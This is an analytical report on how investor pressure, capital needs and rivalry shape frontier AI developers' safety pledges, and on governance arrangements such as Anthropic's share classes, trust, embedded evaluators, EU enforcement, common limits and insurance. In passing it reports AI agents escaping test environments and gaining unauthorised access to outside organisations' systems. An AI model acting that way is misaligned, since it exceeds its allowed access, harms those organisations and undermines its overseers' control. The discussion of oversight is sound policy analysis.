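A company that isn't short of money may still avoid anything that would deter investors, because it expects to need them later. After its share offering, Anthropic had enough money for several years, but its compute commitments through 2045 were more than three times its cash. Its founders and staff also own shares, so they lose money if the share price falls.

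Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering gives some idea of what the company thought investors wanted to hear. Mowshowitz thinks it played down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, it also told investors that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it built AI that could improve itself, and that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. After telling investors that, Anthropic would find it harder to justify a long pause.

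Anthropic's products became less restrictive shortly before its public offering. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic released new versions of its models in September that would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Some users would also see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests, so the change could mean more accurate filters, weaker protection, or both. OpenAI, which was further from a listing, warned the same week that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate work.

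However, not all investors want looser rules. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives objected when federal officials decided case by case who could use frontier models. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

The need to stay attractive to investors is hard to test as an explanation because it can account for almost anything. A developer might drop a safeguard to please investors who want growth, or pause to reassure investors who fear an accident. Nearly every developer is under this pressure all the time, so it can't explain why a pledge changed in one month and not another.

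### How rivalry and the need for capital reinforce each other

When one developer raises a large sum, it can buy more compute and train a better model, which attracts customers. Its rivals then have to raise more money to buy the compute they need to catch up. Investors prefer companies that seem to be winning, so a company that falls behind because of a delay has more trouble raising money.

Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both paused, and $6 billion if neither did. If only one paused, it would earn $2 billion and its rival $14 billion. Whatever its rival does, each developer earns $4 billion more by continuing, so both continue and end up worse off than if both had paused.

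Investors can make this worse by moving money from a developer that pauses alone to its rival. If they shift another $3 billion, the developer that pauses loses $1 billion and the rival earns $17 billion. Continuing is now worth $7 billion more than pausing. Giving both developers an extra $100 billion in cash would not change that difference. A rich developer could survive a pause that would bankrupt a poor one, but it would still lose money by pausing alone. This may be why Anthropic did not keep its promise despite its wealth.

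Developers could agree to pause together, but competition law may be an obstacle. Companies that agree to delay their products are restricting output, which antitrust law often forbids. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage cooperation on safety, and recommends legal protection for such cooperation.

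Both companies have asked for shared limits. In September 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Writing for OpenAI the same week, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company later described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone could lose ground.

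These requests make sense if rivalry is the main obstacle, because a rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of pausing first. But they are weaker evidence of this than they seem, since a leading company might also want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and it risks very little by asking for a law that may never pass.

### Why a handful of cases can't settle the cause

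The table of pledge changes covers only three companies, and several possible causes were usually present at once. When Anthropic dropped its promise, competition was intense, governments had moved slowly, one of its models was close to a threshold, and the company expected to need more capital. Removing any one of these might have changed the decision, or none might have been enough alone.

The cases also influence one another. OpenAI added its clause on rivals six months after Anthropic added a similar one, so the two changes aren't independent evidence about the effects of competition. And outsiders learn about a pledge mostly when a company changes it or has to apply it to a model, so they wouldn't count a case where executives quietly turned down an investor who wanted a faster release.

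*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including developers' voluntary commitments. Oversight looked weakest where AI was most capable, but the institutions in those cases were also the weakest by design. Rost concluded that six cases could reveal patterns but not establish causes. Similarly, frontier developers have unusually large capital needs, unusually strong rivals and few binding rules, so no comparison among them can isolate the effect of money.

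The best comparison would be a frontier developer with no need for capital and no serious rivals, but none exists. Google comes closest to having no need for capital, but it competes as hard as any other developer.

Internal documents could be more informative than additional cases. The emails and notes that became public through Musk's lawsuit show what OpenAI's founders thought they could afford and what they feared from Google. No comparable documents about Anthropic's February 2026 decision are public, so the main evidence is what the company and its staff chose to say afterwards.

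## Arrangements meant to protect safety decisions from funders

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 on terms that give its suppliers a claim on its profits but almost no votes. Other ways to protect safety decisions depend on outside inspectors, limits that would bind every developer, or money set aside before a company needs it. Several are already in force, but most of the financial ones are only ideas.

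### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of share, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes in detail.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Suppliers and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
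| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the chip and cloud companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering received only non-voting Class N shares. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, also hold Class N shares. A supplier therefore can't use its stake to vote out a director who delays a model. If it sells the shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become voting shares, and the buyer gets the votes.

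Limits on the size of a supplier's stake offer less protection. Amazon already owns more than its agreed maximum of 12%, so either it waived the limit or the agreement counts the shares differently.

Suppliers also have powers that don't depend on votes. Their contracts set when Anthropic can draw promised funding and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that these rights aren't evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

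The share sale weakened some of those powers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the $20 billion it had promised to provide later if conditions were met. AMD bought $2.5 billion of shares, which counted towards a $5 billion commitment that depended on the delivery and use of its chips. Anthropic therefore has about $12.5 billion in cash that it might otherwise have received only by meeting its funders' conditions.

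The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many shares the company sells, which lets them choose the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect. Before the offering, preferred shareholders elected one of those three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic's investors have therefore lost influence as the company raised more money, the opposite of what Kaplan and Stromberg found in ordinary venture-backed companies. Anthropic could insist on this because so many investors wanted its shares. Such terms have also become common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

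If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, so a serious disagreement could shift the decision from the founders to public investors. The share also lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

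The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. A funder who wants an earlier release has to persuade directors whom shareholders can't remove, and the trustees can replace a director who gives in too easily.

The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is vacant. As of early October 2026, one of its four seats had been empty since May, according to loops. That left the trust and the shareholders with three directors each. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

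The trustees have little direct power over models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy. By contrast, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because before the offering Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes that this was to let the trust intervene through its directors.

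It is less clear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

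### Who can overrule the trust

A supermajority of stockholders could amend Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The lawyers presented the rule as a safeguard for stockholders, but critics saw it as a loophole. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees or abolish the trust.

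Outsiders couldn't settle the question for years because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. The company's charter contained no way to override the trust. Even converting the trust's special share into ordinary shares required the trust's consent, so loops reasoned that any override must be in the unpublished agreement. Anthropic filed the agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus in October 2026.

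Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through their Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. According to Rijo, employees lose them if they go to work for a competitor.

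On this reading, Anthropic's funders can't get rid of the trust by themselves, but the executives it is meant to oversee can if their staff support them. Staff might well refuse, since many fear that Anthropic's strongest models are unsafe. But they may also own shares, and in 2023 most OpenAI employees sided with their chief executive against the board while a sale of their own shares was at stake.

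### Why keeping investors out may not make a developer safer

Taking a decision away from investors protects safety only if the people who make it instead are more cautious. Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but each would still keep shares worth about $4 billion. They may also want to beat their rivals regardless of the share price.

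Founders have weakened safety practices without any known request from investors. Anthropic's own executives dropped its promise to pause and gave competition as a main reason. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report while its founder, Elon Musk, was in charge. A rule against investor interference would not have prevented either decision.

Non-voting shares also deny a vote to investors who want more caution. A fund that owns shares in several developers may want Anthropic to slow down, but it can't outvote the founders, and a supplier that wants the same can't vote at all.

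The trustees' backgrounds matter for the same reason. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can consult specialists, but they would have to recognise when they needed advice and be willing to act on it against the founders' judgement.

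The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release, though most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Evaluators with such access can notice when a company runs fewer tests or quietly relaxes a safeguard, which would make it harder for a funder to obtain a concession secretly.

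Anthropic gave this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

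A delay matters most when it lasts until after the company has made its decision. If a company releases a model in March and the evaluators' warning appears in May, the warning can affect only what the company does next. Redactions are harder to judge because readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

Even full access doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise a problem. OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from its escaped AI agents in May 2026, but didn't understand how serious it was until an audit in July. Publication can still help other companies. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

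The main weakness of embedded evaluators is that they have access but, so far, no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose strengthening outside control in three stages. A company would first publish who can halt a model and how long its checks take compared with building the model. A contract would then give an outside supervisor the power to stop work, and a law would eventually make the arrangement binding. They call a power to stop work "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

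### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. The commitment is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

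An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules, including rules about who may approve a release. That would make it riskier for executives to bend a rule for an investor or to meet a sales target. It also helps that Google and Nvidia, which both fund and supply other developers, have made the same promise.

However, minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, an auditor may have little to measure a company against except the company's own policies. An auditor can also accurately report that a company followed its policy even if that policy is weak, and an auditor that depends on the company for fees has a reason to soften its criticism.

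### The European Union's powers

Funders can't negotiate away a legal duty the way they might a voluntary pledge. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the European Union, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

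A fine of 3% of the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI expects in 2026 would be about $1 billion. That is a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of California's law on safety frameworks, but OpenAI burns that much cash in eight or nine days. Losing the European market would cost a developer far more. It would also hurt the developer's investors, so they would have their own reason to want the rules followed.

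The Commission hasn't yet shown how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported earlier that some lawyers think the law's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the law would be weakest for models a company uses only internally, which may include its most powerful ones.

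### Common limits on every developer

In the earlier example of two developers, each could earn up to $7 billion more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the other did. A common limit with a penalty of more than $7 billion would make pausing the better choice for both.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

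Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) For a text of *N* words,

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>N</sub>)*<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive as a single number that a developer can calculate before a model has learned to do anything dangerous with its knowledge.

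Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a developer could stop improving a model's predictions just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make it much better at hacking or research, and the model's perplexity might hardly change.

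Kaplan's objection to the measure doesn't rule out a common limit. A combination of measures would be harder to game, but also harder for developers to agree on. A limit would still need inspectors to check the figures and a penalty for cheating, and neither company can impose one on the other. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei himself considers stronger forms of global agreement unlikely, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites from 1987.

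### The antitrust objection

Competition law treats some forms of cooperation between developers more harshly than others. Felstead lists four forms: joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling compute for safety work, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause is especially open to legal challenge because it restricts output.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

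Felstead considers two main remedies. Congress could protect safety cooperation by law, as it already does for some joint research and information sharing, or regulators could publish guidance on what companies may do. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to a formal exemption. Guidance is quicker and easier to correct, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a private lawsuit.

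An exemption is risky because companies could use safety talks to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. As of early December, the common limits remain a proposal.

### A reserve for overruns and pauses

None of the arrangements described so far would prevent a developer from running short of money, but a reserve could. The reserve described here is this report's own suggestion, and no developer has announced it. A company would base the amount on the overruns of similar past projects, a method called reference class forecasting.

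OpenAI's autumn 2025 forecast implied spending of about $47 billion in 2026. In Flyvbjerg's data, 18% of IT projects ran more than 50% over budget, so a 50% reserve would have been enough for the other 82%. For OpenAI, that reserve would have been $23.5 billion. OpenAI is now likely to spend $33 billion more than planned, and extra revenue will cover only $5 billion of that. The reserve would have covered all but $4.5 billion of the remaining $28 billion. IT projects may also be the wrong comparison for OpenAI's spending.

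A larger difficulty is that executives can spend a reserve on a bigger training run. A company could guard against this by keeping part of the money in a separate account, to be used only to pay its bills during a safety pause. Directors without shares in the company could control withdrawals. The Anthropic-like company in the earlier example would need about $15.5 billion to survive three months without serving any customers.

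Anthropic already has about sixteen times that amount in unrestricted cash and no longer promises to pause. A reserve would therefore be more useful to a developer with less money, but it would still need to be paired with a stop condition.

### A safety budget that grows with the company

One weakness of OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute was that the amount stayed fixed as the company grew. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund avoids this problem. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund. Its board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The first 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

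Anthropic plans to use the fund for purposes such as large charitable donations, not for its safety research, which it keeps inside the company because that work also has commercial value. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but the executives who set the safety budget must also pay for products.

A developer could apply the same idea to compute, though this too is an original suggestion. It would reserve a fixed percentage of each quarter's supply for safety research and let its embedded evaluators publish how much researchers used. Five percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $500 million. Outsiders would then notice if executives took chips from safety researchers to serve customers. Executives might still relabel ordinary product work as safety research, so the evaluators would need an agreed definition and the right to reject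 a project.

### Pause clauses in compute and loan contracts

A pause clause, another original suggestion, would let a developer postpone some payments under its compute contracts during a genuine safety halt. The developer and supplier would agree on it before signing, when the developer may still be able to choose another supplier.

Published accounts of Anthropic's contracts describe no such clause. But Rijo found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out, so the public can't be certain that none exists.

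Broadcom's agreement to accept notes instead of rent suggests that suppliers can charge for deferring payment. At Broadcom's normal interest rate, deferring Anthropic's entire third-quarter compute bill by a year would cost about $920 million. A developer with little cash might still prefer that expense to resuming work before its safeguards were ready.

The clause would need a trigger that the developer doesn't control. Otherwise a developer with too few customers could declare a safety emergency to avoid paying for chips it no longer wanted. An embedded evaluator or a regulator could confirm that the danger was real. The chip owner's loan agreements would need a matching clause, because a company whose only income is rent on its chips can't defer that rent unless its lenders also defer its loan payments. Suppliers would probably charge more for contracts with such a clause, and a developer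 already short of money might turn it down to save money.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would give a developer a financial reason to be careful even if it couldn't afford to pay for an accident. The developer in the earlier example has $10 billion of assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. If the chance of that harm is one in a thousand each year, the developer's own expected loss without insurance is only $10 million a year, so a safety measure that halves the risk is worth $5 million a year to it. With full cover, a fair premium would be $200 million a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $100 million. A measure that costs $50 million a year would therefore make financial sense only if the developer were insured.

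An insurer can also act as a private inspector. It can require safeguards before offering cover, monitor the developer, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse claims caused by gross negligence. The developer's investors would then have to weigh a faster release against a higher premium or the loss of cover.

Frontier developers face no such insurance requirement. Trout proposes one that would cover catastrophes but not routine losses. He favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. If one developer caused a disaster, the others would share the cost, so each would have a reason to monitor the rest. He would also bar a company from relying on an insurer it owns outright, since it would then be insuring itself.

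Insurance can make people less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout accepts this and argues that insurers reduce harm only if their monitoring outweighs this effect. Insurers in other industries have sometimes failed to reduce harm, for example by charging too little to win customers or by encouraging box-ticking. Insurers also lack a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. In the example, an insurer that put the risk at one in ten thousand would charge $20 million, and the $50 million safety measure would no longer pay for itself.
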